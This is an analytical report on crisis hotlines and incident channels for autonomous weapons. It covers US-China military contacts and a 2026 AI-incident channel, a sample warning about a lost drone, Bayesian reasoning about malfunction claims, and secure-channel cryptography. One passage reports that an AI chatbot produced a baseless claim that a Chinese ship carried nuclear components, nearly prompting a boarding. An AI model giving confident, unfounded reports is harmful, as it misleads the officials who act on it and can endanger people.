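The drone's operator took no part in these exchanges. Belarus could report a position and a direction, but the operator knew the drone's route, its warhead and whether anyone could still turn it back. Drones of this kind mostly fly to preset coordinates, so the operator can predict where a drone on course will end up. The operator's knowledge matters more when an autonomous weapon chooses its target on arrival, because a neighbouring country could not work out the danger from the weapon's course alone.

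### When China did not take the call

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and another between their defence establishments since 2008. In 2020, American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, allegedly used the defence hotline to tell his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. Ruhl counts this among the few publicly known cases in which a hotline appears to have calmed a situation. But a promise to announce an attack is hard to believe, and the fear may have faded mainly because no attack came.

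The refusal in February 2023 also concerned an uncrewed craft whose owner said it had gone astray. A large Chinese balloon had spent several days crossing the United States. China said publicly that it was a civilian airship blown off course by the wind, but only after the Pentagon had disclosed the flight. The Americans considered it a surveillance balloon and shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

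China openly refused the call, so nothing suggests a technical fault. American and Chinese officials seem to disagree about what such a line is for. According to CNAS, Beijing treats military contact as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, whereas Washington thinks it matters most when relations are worst. Shugart adds that China may want American commanders to feel some danger near its coast so that they stay away. On that view, a reliable hotline would work against China's interests by making American patrols safer.

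The American and Chinese militaries resumed senior contacts after a summit in November 2023. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that China's defence minister broke off the talks a year later by declining to meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin. China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

Contacts have since become much more regular. In early November 2025 Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, met the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, and announced that they had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", with details to follow, according to The Watch, a defence publication. At talks that December the US again called for a wider range of contacts between the two militaries, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*.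 In mid-2026 Alvaro Smith, the US official who led those talks, spoke of repairing a "once-broken" channel. The examples in his *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy* are attachés and regular senior meetings, and do not include a new line that a duty officer could use at night.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The governments also agreed to create a separate channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the Chinese statement on the summit gave few details.

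The follow-up has been inconclusive. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the American account. The Chinese defence ministry stressed carrying out what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). In mid-November the *South China Morning Post* reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the memorandum. Tserkovny (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, relayed that report and said the two sides were trying to reach agreement before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

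They met there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a planned action plan for "strategic stability" but no signing of the memorandum. The same day, China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention hotlines, drones or AI.

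Chinese and US naval officers meanwhile met in Shanghai and reviewed how the two sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Shugart reads these rules as hardly covering uncrewed craft, and there is no sign that the officers changed this. It is not yet known whether China will take a call after the next shootdown or collision, which will be the real test of the past year's contacts.

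### Why some calls got an answer

The public record of these exchanges is very selective. Ruhl notes that most crisis communications are classified and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline. What becomes public usually suits someone, as when the Pentagon announced China's refusal in 2023 and Belarus announced its own warnings. A routine call that quickly settled a problem would normally leave no public trace. It is therefore impossible to say how often rivals answer, or how many clashes their answers have prevented.

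The equipment seems to have very little effect on whether hostile forces talk, since China took Milley's call and refused Austin's with the same lines available. Routine use probably helps more, because officers who speak every day know the procedure and can tell when something is unusual. But states also tend to use a line often where they already need it, as Russia did over Syria, so routine use may partly result from a shared interest in talking. Routine can also cause delay when officers are used to speaking to one particular person and that person is away, as happened over Deir ez-Zor.

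The officers at both ends of a call need enough authority to do what the call requires. The Belarusian duty officers needed very little, since they only passed on what their radar showed. The officer in Qatar needed the power to stop an attack, and the Russians on the phone about Khasham would have needed power over Wagner. A call about a lost autonomous weapon would be more like the calls to Qatar and about Khasham, because the officer who answers has to be able to reach someone who can disable the weapon and be allowed to admit to a rival that the weapon exists.

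Shared interest best explains why some armed forces answered and others did not, though interests can change quickly. Russia and the United States both wanted to avoid collisions over Syria and to prevent a missile launch from being misread. Poland and Belarus both wanted to know what was flying towards them. China saw little to gain from discussing a balloon that the Americans had already shot down.

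A government that loses control of a weapon has a particular reason to stay silent, because calling the other side means admitting a mistake. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, without a warhead, which flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed. Although the two armies have had a hotline for decades, Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India acknowledged the accident publicly two days later. The missile was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, so a call might not have arrived in time, but it could have spared Pakistan two days of uncertainty. There seems to be no public record of a government phoning a rival to say it had lost control of an uncrewed weapon that was still in the air.

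## What would a channel for autonomous weapon incidents have to say, and would it be believed?

A duty officer who has lost a weapon would find it easier to phone a rival if their governments had already agreed what the call should contain and how the other side would respond. Several proposals would create such agreements, drawing on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

### What states would tell each other

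Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Under it, an armed force would tell its rivals about autonomous systems it might send into a disputed area. Rival officers could ask questions through military consultations, and possibly through a hotline during an incident. The agreement would also set rules for how the systems behave when they meet foreign forces, mainly at sea and in the air.

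One proposed model is prize law, which began in the twelfth century and governed which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships had to identify themselves and how to keep their crews safe. Captains at sea acted largely on their own, as an autonomous weapon does when it has no radio link. Rules about conduct have a practical advantage because a rival can see whether a drone keeps its distance but can't inspect its software.

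Prize law also shows how such rules can collapse. In the First World War, submarines could obey it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A rule that made drones broadcast their position would probably collapse too once an enemy used the broadcasts to shoot them down. A rule that puts those who obey it at little disadvantage, such as staying out of an agreed strip along a border, is more likely to last. Horowitz and Scharre suggest such off-limits areas, but expect trouble where two states claim the same territory, because keeping drones away might look like giving up the claim.

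Horowitz and Scharre also discuss marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. Officers in neutral State C could use a mark to tell whether anyone was steering the drone on their radar, and so whether it was worth demanding that it turn back. But marks are easy to fake. A government could mark a remotely piloted drone as autonomous to have an excuse ready. They warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

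A state could also announce rules for its own systems without waiting for an agreement. One proposed example is a declaration that an autonomous ship will fire back if anyone fires on it. If every state's systems fired only in response, none would start a fight. However, a weapon that defends itself is harder to stop when it goes astray. If State A's lost drone could return fire, State C could not shoot it down without risking a pilot, and A would have to mention this in its warning.

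The 2024 CNAS report on uncrewed ships and aircraft is more specific and focuses on the United States and China. It proposes that the United States and its allies first declare the rules they intend to follow. Washington would then negotiate a minimal version of these rules with Beijing through their existing maritime talks, and later a fuller one. Under the fuller version, the two sides would, where feasible, share radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could contact uncrewed ones. They would also avoid blinding an uncrewed craft's navigation sensors or interfering with its control link.

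The report also recommends a way to indicate that an operator has lost control of a craft, which is the proposal closest to the case of A's drone. If the drone itself sent the signal, C would receive it even though A did not know where the drone was. But the drone would have to detect the problem, which is easy when the radio link breaks and much harder when the software misidentifies a water tanker as a fuel truck.

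CNAS assessed its options in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. It concluded that the United States, China or both might set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis between them. An attack on an uncrewed craft kills no one, so it can serve as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, and a leader who wants that option has little interest in rules against it. An exercise can only suggest how officials might behave, but the proposed terms also make the measures easy to set aside. Either side could exempt its uncrewed systems at any time from everything except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. The measures are therefore more likely to prevent a crisis than to contain one.

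The UN talks had not reached this level of detail when Puscas studied them in 2024. That same year, Ruhl called for a US-China hotline for AI incidents, and the two governments have since agreed to create something similar.

| Arrangement | Who notifies | What they report | What the receiver should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement, proposed 2021 | The armed force that deploys the system | Possible deployments in disputed areas, and answers about the system's behaviour | Raise questions with the other military and follow the agreed rules of conduct |
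| Measures for uncrewed craft, proposed 2024 | The operator or the craft | Loss of control, plus routine signals | Avoid blinding the craft's sensors or cutting its control link |
| US-China channel, agreed 2026 | Either government | "AI incidents", without a public definition | Not public |

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The channel grew out of trade talks between the US and China. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that US officials disclosed plans for an incident line before the presidents met in Washington in late September.

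The US and Chinese announcements after the summit are almost identical. In the text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI incidents" instead and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

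Each text has one sentence on the channel. Neither defines an incident, names the offices at each end, sets a deadline for reporting or explains what the receiver should do. Neither specifies whether the channel covers weapons. The Chinese text mentions the planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately, after the eight numbered points, which suggests that the AI channel is mainly for something other than military crises.

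Officials' other remarks suggest they have civilian software in mind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). A drone that has lost its radio link fits neither description well. If economic officials run the channel, a warning about a drone would reach people who have no radar and cannot give orders to a pilot. They would at least need instructions to pass it to the military at once.

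Whether a near miss earlier in 2026 counts as an autonomous weapon incident depends on the definition. *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, relays a CNN report of 18 September, based on four sources, that an intelligence analyst at the US special operations command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. US aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. The Pentagon did not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the case.

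Huxiu links this episode to the creation of the channel only because the dates are close, and neither government has made the connection. It is also unclear whether the episode would count as an incident, because the Americans corrected the mistake before anyone boarded the ship. If near misses count, the United States would have to tell China that it had almost seized a Chinese ship based on a chatbot's output. The Pentagon seems unlikely to volunteer that, since it would not discuss the case with CNN.

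The November exchange was supposed to settle such questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary for a Chinese audience, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been very short in September and that China and the United States planned to move on to specifics in November. It lists the undecided questions, including what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. Huxiu expected a dispute over whether one side could decide alone that an incident was serious enough.

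According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the formal AI dialogue took place in November. Neither government seems to have published an account of one, or any decision on thresholds, staffing or weapons. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

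In a television interview on 20 November, after Shenzhen, Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The first version would seem to rule out a drone that picks its own targets, but the second would allow A's drone, because an officer launched it. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

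### A message about a drone out of control

No government has published a format for such a warning, so the following example, with all details invented, shows what A might send to C. The drone loses its link at 14:02 UTC, and A sends the message six minutes later.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Identity | State A air operations centre, message 1, 14:08. One uncrewed aircraft, number 317. We have had no contact with it since 14:02 and do not control it. |
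| Last position | At 14:02: 24 km west of border marker 6, flying east at 180 km/h, height 900 m. |
| Armament | Two air-to-ground missiles, range 8 km. It may attack any vehicle it takes for a fuel truck, including water tankers. It will not fire at aircraft. |
| Remaining endurance | Fuel until about 14:58. |
| How to recognise it | Grey, V-shaped tail, propeller at the rear, wingspan 11 m, no lights, transponder off. |
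| Permission | You may destroy it. We will not treat this as a hostile act. This applies only to aircraft 317 and ends at 15:15. |
| Next contact | We will call at 14:15, or sooner if we regain control. Please tell us if you see it. |

C can use this without knowing why the link failed, so A doesn't have to reveal that its radio is vulnerable to jamming. The line about targets is more sensitive but more useful than the rest of the armament entry. With it, C can clear tankers off the roads near the border, and C's pilots know they can approach the drone.

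C would not normally need A's permission to shoot down an armed drone in its own airspace. By giving permission, A tells C that it will not retaliate. The permission could also cover a drone that C's pilots can reach only on the other side of the border. It has to be narrow, because A may have other drones in the area that are working properly. The extra 17 minutes after the drone's fuel is estimated to run out allow for error.

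C can check some of this quickly. CNAS sorts facts about uncrewed craft by whether a rival could verify them, and advises building agreements on those it could. In its view, a rival could verify a craft's position, movement, markings and broadcasts, and in some cases its weapons. The rival could not verify whether the craft is autonomous, how its operators have programmed it to respond in an emergency or how its owner would react to losing it. C's radar and pilots could therefore confirm the drone's position, speed and shape within minutes, but C would have to take A's word that A had lost control of it and would not retaliate. A correct position shows that the sender knows about this particular aircraft, but it does not prove the rest of the message, since a deliberate attacker also knows where its drone is.

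The clinic in the strip of State B needs a much shorter message, telling it to keep all tankers off the road until 15:15. The clinic does not need the drone's position or a description of its tail, which B's air defences could use. B's army might also hear the warning and stop its own fuel trucks for an hour. State A would then lose some targets, but it can't control what the drone attacks anyway.

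### How far a drone flies during a phone call

At 180 km/h the drone covers 3 km a minute. When A sends its message, six minutes after losing contact, the drone could be anywhere within 18 km of its last known position, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres. If the message goes out at 14:20 instead, the radius is 54 km and the area is nine times as large. The last position is then of little use without a radar sighting, and the estimate of remaining fuel becomes the most valuable part of the message.

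The drone would reach the border at about 14:10 if it kept its course, so even the early message leaves C only two minutes before it crosses. That is probably too little for C to stop it at the border, but the drone remains dangerous for another 48 minutes, and C can use that time to find it and clear the roads. A weapon that dives into the first target it finds would not give C that extra time.

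The delays in earlier incidents, 19 minutes in Kunduz and 27 near Deir ez-Zor, suggest how long a relay through several people can take. The two-minute figure in the table is an assumed delay for duty officers who have a direct line and authority to speak.

| Delay | Distance at 180 km/h | Distance at 900 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 km | 30 km |
| 19 minutes | 57 km | 285 km |
| 27 minutes | 81 km | 405 km |

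A call can prevent a strike only if the message and the response together take less time than the weapon needs to reach its target. Suppose the message takes two minutes and a fighter already in the air needs eight more to reach the drone. C then needs ten minutes' warning, in which time the drone covers 30 km at the lower speed or 150 km at the higher. If relaying the message takes 19 minutes instead, the distances rise to 81 km and 405 km. In this example, cutting the relay time would therefore save more time and cost less than using a faster fighter.

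A recall function removes most of these people from the chain, because the operators can turn the weapon back or disable it themselves. But it fails if A has lost the link. Horowitz and Scharre point out that one reason for making a weapon autonomous is to let it keep operating without communications, so its owner may be unable to stop it even after a ceasefire. They compare this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty. A second radio link helps only if the same jamming does not block it.

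If neither a call nor a recall can arrive in time, only decisions made before launch can help. A could program the drone to turn back or disable itself when the link fails, when it nears the border or when a timer runs out. The border rule depends on navigation, which jamming may also disrupt, so a timer is a useful addition. Some weapons would lose much of their military value if they turned back or shut down whenever an enemy jammed them, so their owners will resist such a rule. The owners might accept it near a neutral country, where a mistake would do more political damage.

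C can also prepare by agreeing with A in advance that C may shoot down any armed drone that comes within 5 km of the border from A's side, without calling first. C's pilots would then not have to wait for permission, and A could use its message to explain what they were seeing. Such a rule makes the most difference where both sides have autonomous systems, since these could exchange fire before either duty officer had picked up the phone.

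### Is "the machine did it" a cheap excuse?

A government that deliberately attacks its neighbour can claim that its drone malfunctioned. The claim is easy to make, and outsiders can't see what the software was doing. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such a claim should change the victim's belief that the attack was deliberate. The numbers below are illustrative, because there seems to be no count of past malfunction claims to base them on.

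Suppose a drone from A has hit a border post in C. Before hearing from A, C's government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that it was an accident. It assumes that A would always report a genuine accident, and that a deliberate attacker would claim an accident 80 per cent of the time. Then

P(accident, given the claim) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.86 ≈ 0.35.

Out of 100 such attacks, 30 would be accidents followed by true claims, and 56 would be deliberate attacks followed by false ones. Only 30 of the 86 claims would be true. A's phone call would therefore raise C's belief that the attack was an accident only from 0.30 to 0.35, which gives A little reason to make an embarrassing call.

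Now suppose A supports its claim with evidence that only 10 per cent of deliberate attackers could fake convincingly. The 56 false claims fall to 7, and C's belief rises to 30/37, or about 0.81. A is no more honest than before, but C has more reason to believe the claim because fewer attackers could have made it convincingly.

The assumption that governments always report genuine accidents is generous. India, for example, took two days to acknowledge its stray missile publicly in 2022. Sometimes the evidence will also have burned with the drone. The table shows what happens if A reports, or can prove, only half of its genuine accidents. The starting belief is 0.3 throughout.

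| Deliberate attackers who make the claim | Genuine accidents followed by the claim | C's belief after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.35 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.68 |

In the second row, the claim makes C less inclined to believe there was an accident. This happens if lying governments are more likely than honest ones to claim a malfunction. Routinely reporting small mishaps could reverse this over time, because the other side would get used to hearing true reports.

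C's starting belief matters as much as the evidence. State B, which is at war with A, has good reason to think almost every strike is deliberate. If B starts with a 0.05 probability that a strike was a malfunction, the same strong evidence raises that probability to only about 0.34. A channel for malfunction claims is therefore more promising between rivals at peace, or between a belligerent and a neutral neighbour, than between enemies at war. A warning to the people in danger is still worth sending between enemies, because those people can take shelter whether or not they believe the explanation.

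C can decide what to do without being certain. If its government considers retaliating for an accident just as bad as failing to answer a deliberate attack, it should hold back when the probability of an accident is above 0.5. Only the strong evidence, which raises that probability to 0.81, would change C's decision, because the bare claim raises it only from 0.30 to 0.35. If retaliating for an accident seems three times as bad, the threshold is 0.25, and C would have held back before A called. The bare claim changes the decision only if C's threshold is between 0.30 and 0.35.

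Tamper-proof records could provide evidence that is hard to fake, and so could the timing of the call. A government that wants its drone to reach the target has little reason to tell the victim where the drone is and how to shoot it down. A warning like the sample message, sent with 50 minutes of fuel left, is therefore much more convincing than an apology after the explosion. The same message sent one minute before impact is very weak evidence, because C can no longer act on it.

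Even an early warning is not conclusive, because A could sacrifice a cheap drone to see how C's air defences respond. CNAS notes the reverse case, in which a state might deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to study its programming. If the drone is slow enough, C could reveal less by sending up an ordinary patrol and keeping its best radars switched off.

The number of weapons involved is weaker evidence of intent than it would be with crewed aircraft. Twenty pilots are unlikely to get lost on the same night, but a shared software fault or jamming might well send twenty drones off course together. Where the drones went is better evidence, because drones scattered over fields and forests fit an accident better than drones that all arrive at one airfield.

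Sometimes neither explanation is quite right. Horowitz and Scharre describe autonomous systems that work exactly as programmed but do something their commander would not have wanted in the circumstances. A's drone would be an example if it attacked the water tanker because its instructions were too broad. Calling the attack a malfunction would then be false, even though A did not intend it. It is safer for A to write "we did not order this attack" than to blame the software, because a later investigation is less likely to contradict the denial.

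If governments could escape all consequences by blaming a machine, they would have less reason to keep their weapons under control, and a deliberate attacker could make the same excuse. States could agree in advance that, whether or not an attack was an accident, the weapon's owner must pay compensation and ground that type of weapon until it has found the fault. An honest operator would probably ground the weapon anyway, but a deliberate attacker would lose the use of it mid-campaign and might prefer to admit the attack.

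## How can a channel be secured between parties that distrust each other?

State C can only weigh A's warning about a lost drone if it knows that the warning came from A. State B could fake such a warning to get C to shoot down a drone that A still controls, and anyone who intercepts a genuine one learns where an armed drone is flying. Cryptography can verify the sender and keep the message secret even if A and C distrust each other, as long as each can check the procedure for itself.

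### The properties a channel needs

Confidentiality means that only the intended recipients can read a message. A convoy's route must stay secret until the convoy arrives, but a witness's name may have to stay secret for decades. The difference matters because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and try to decrypt them years later on a better computer.

Authentication is proof that a message comes from the party it names and that nobody has altered it. Both the clinic and A's liaison office need it, because B could impersonate either one just as easily. For example, B could pose as the liaison office and send a water tanker down the wrong road. A receiver should demand more proof when acting on a fake message would do more harm. The clinic can act on a doubtful call to hold back a tanker for an hour, because a hoax would do little harm. A command that disables a weapon needs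 much stronger proof, because otherwise B would send it repeatedly.

Availability means that messages get through despite damage or attack, and encryption does not improve it. If one route is down 5 per cent of the time, adding an equally reliable second route cuts the time without any connection to 0.25 per cent, provided the two fail independently. A power cut or jammer that affects both at once removes most of that gain.

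Metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, can be dangerous even if the content stays secret. An armed group that sees a clinic contacting A's liaison office every evening might take the staff for spies. One countermeasure is to send an encrypted message of fixed length every minute, with filler when there is nothing to report. At one kilobyte each, these messages total about 1.4 megabytes a day. A radio or satellite phone can still reveal its position when it transmits, which is a bigger problem for a convoy than for a clinic whose location the armed forces already know.

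The parties also have to choose whether an outsider should be able to verify later who wrote a message. If A signs a message digitally, C can show it to a court, which can check the signature with A's public key. If A and C instead authenticate messages with a key they share, C knows that A wrote the message because C did not. An outsider can't be sure, since C could also have produced it. An officer reporting an embarrassing mistake will probably prefer the shared key, but its protection is limited because radar tracks or phone records may convince the outsider anyway.

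The four uses of a channel need different mixtures of these properties.

| Use | What to keep secret, and for how long | Most urgent need | Proof for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection before a strike | A convoy's route, until it arrives | Delivery to every chosen armed force | Useful, because a signed receipt shows that the notice arrived |
| Handling an incident | The weapon's position, while it flies | A connection within minutes | May discourage the operator from calling |
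| Verification of promises | The weapon's design and tactics, for years | Records that nobody can alter unnoticed | Needed if an inspector has to convince both sides |
| Accountability afterwards | Names of witnesses, perhaps for life | Preservation of the original records | Essential |

One system could serve several of these uses with different settings. A could send C an unsigned warning within minutes and a signed account after the drone has come down, if they had agreed in advance when the signed account was due.

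### How two hostile offices exchange keys

Suppose A and B are at war, their air operations centres want a line to each other, and their officers can meet once in C. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Each office obtains a device from a supplier it trusts. The device creates a secret key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key.
2. The officers meet and hand over the public keys. It does no harm if someone copies these, but a substituted key would be dangerous.
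3. Each office computes a long check code from the key it received and reads it back over a separate route, such as a phone call between officers who met in C. If someone swapped the key on the way home, the codes differ.
4. For each session, both devices create new temporary keys, exchange the public halves and combine them with the long-term keys into one shared session key.
5. The devices encrypt each message with the session key, number it and add an authentication code. The receiving device rejects messages that someone has altered or sent twice.
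6. The offices replace their long-term keys on agreed dates. If the enemy captures a device, its owner cancels the key through a backup route that the officers also agreed on in C.

The check code in step 3 has to be long. If it had only six digits, an intruder could generate keys until one gave the right code. This would take about a million tries, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

Step 4 relies on a method called Diffie-Hellman, which lets two parties compute the same secret from numbers they exchange in the open. Noise, a public framework for designing secure channel protocols, uses it in all its handshakes. An example with small numbers shows the principle. Offices A and B both know the numbers 5 and 23. A picks the secret number 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. B picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. A then raises 19 to the power of 6,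 B raises 8 to the power of 15, and both divide by 23 and get the remainder 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 8 and 19 but neither secret number. With numbers this small, they could try all the possibilities, so real systems use numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits.

Suppose an intruder on the line picks 3 as a secret number and sends both offices 10, the remainder of 5³, in place of the numbers they sent each other.

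| | A receives | A's key | B receives | B's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intruder | 19 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Intruder on the line | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

The intruder can compute both keys, 6 and 5, so they can decrypt each message, change it and encrypt it again for the other side. A and B wouldn't notice this from the messages alone, but they would discover it if they compared their keys, or codes computed from them. The long-term keys from the meeting in C make this check automatic, because an intruder without the matching secret keys can't complete the handshake.

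A clinic with a few hours of electricity a day needs a key agreement protocol that works when the other side is offline. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) describes one from the messaging service Signal, in which the receiver leaves public keys on a server in advance. The protocol protects recorded messages against future quantum computers and gives the sender a form of deniability. Its authentication still depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so someone with such a machine might be able to impersonate the clinic. The server could also hand out a false key, so users should still compare check codes.

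### The tapes of 1963

The Moscow-Washington line avoided most of this mathematics. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created it provided for a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Cipher machines at both ends encrypted the messages with punched paper tape. The *Annex to the Agreement* that later modernised the line calls this "one-time tape" equipment and keeps the 1963 procedure for supplying the tapes.

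The tape carried random characters, each a row of five positions with or without a hole. In the teleprinter code, the letter A is 11000. If the next character on the tape was 10110, the machine sent a 1 wherever the two differed and a 0 wherever they matched. The result, 01110, is the code for C. The receiver had a copy of the tape and turned C back into A by the same operation. An eavesdropper who picked up the C learned nothing about the original, because all 32 tape characters were equally likely and each would have produced C from a different original character. This security is perfect as long as the tape is truly random, nobody else has a copy and the operators never use it twice.

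Each government made the tapes for the messages it sent and handed them to the other's embassy in its own capital. The US embassy in Moscow passed the Soviet tapes on to Washington, and the Soviet embassy in Washington passed the American tapes on to Moscow. If someone had swapped a tape on the way, the next test message would have come out as nonsense. Secret copying was the greater danger, because it would have left no trace in the messages.

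Neither side had to reveal its own ciphers. The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of cipher machines. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* (2024), a Norwegian company made the system used at both ends. The machine only combined two streams of characters, so owning one revealed nothing about how Washington protected its other messages. The memorandum doesn't explain why the two governments chose this method, but it's hard to see how they could have shared a more secret one.

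One-time tape uses up one character of key for every character of text, so somebody has to keep delivering tape, which would be difficult for two warring countries that have closed their embassies. It also doesn't authenticate the text. Someone who could tamper with the cable and correctly guessed that a certain C stood for A could have replaced it with the code for any other letter without knowing the tape. Modern ciphers prevent this with the authentication code in step 5. A computerised system replaced the tapes in the early 1980s.

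### CATALINK

CATALINK is a proposed text-message line between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, for use before, during or after a nuclear exchange. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has worked on it since 2019 and wants it to supplement existing hotlines. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), from the institute, describes three parts. The Puck is a small device on which a leader writes and reads encrypted messages, the Broker chooses a route for each message, and the ROCCS is an always-on worldwide network that carries messages when ordinary connections fail.

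The design is meant to make trust between the users unnecessary. Its hardware and software are open for anyone to inspect, and each state would build its own devices through suppliers it trusts. The cryptography is meant to be "simple enough to be reviewed and adopted by skeptical international competitors", in the words of Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google who proposed the original idea (*Security Through Simplicity*, 2020). The device's core software would come with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires, but the proof can't show that a factory built the chip as designed or that nobody stole the keys.

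As in 1963, senders would control how their own messages are protected. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), CATALINK's founding report, lets each sender choose a cipher and requires users to exchange secret keys in person. Nine leaders form 36 pairs, so they would need 72 keys if each direction had its own, which is manageable. A hundred aid organisations and armed forces would form 4,950 pairs, so a humanitarian channel would have to use public keys, and would need only a hundred of them. The report also suggests public keys for wider versions of CATALINK.

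The ROCCS would be a mesh network, in which many devices relay each other's messages and find a new path when one fails. According to the founding report, a wireless mesh was the only network available in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The report proposes running the ROCCS all the time, because equipment that sits idle until an emergency tends not to work, and because a constant stream of encrypted traffic hides the moment when leaders start talking. It also proposes "distress codes" that users could send to warn that someone has compromised the system.

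A message would take about ten minutes at best, including starting the device, writing, slow radio transmission and a first translation. Messages that the users had agreed on and translated beforehand would be faster. A warning about a lost drone suits this format because only the position, time and aircraft number change.

CATALINK remains far from operational. In 2020 its founders estimated that they could launch the network with nine to fourteen states within two years. In March 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* still called it a "blueprint", and two months later the brief still included an appeal for state supporters. n2vi's *hotline*, on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes the published code as a proof of concept that has exchanged a few messages but is "a long way from a product". Switzerland and Germany fund the project through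 2027, according to the Institute. There is no public sign that any nuclear-armed state has agreed to use it.

Even a finished CATALINK would not connect A's duty officer with C's. The developers want to restrict it to heads of government and their designated successors, because states would be very unlikely to exchange keys for anyone else and because it must be clear in a crisis who speaks for a country. *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) reports that some participants in a 2023 workshop thought such a system might be more useful between commanders. The licence lets anyone reuse the code, so A and C could build a separate line from it without joining CATALINK.

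### What people use now

Aid workers and liaison officers mostly rely on ordinary tools. OCHA emailed its notices to the coalition in Yemen, MSF phoned and texted during the attack on Kunduz, and World Central Kitchen's headquarters used WhatsApp to reach its convoy in Gaza. Participants in Wehsener and Mishra's workshop said that diplomats sometimes use WhatsApp and Signal for informal talks in a crisis. They worried most about the devices, which are usually personal phones.

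| Tool | Who else may read the content | How the receiver recognises the sender | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone call | The network operator, and whoever has access to its network | Number and voice | Callers can fake both |
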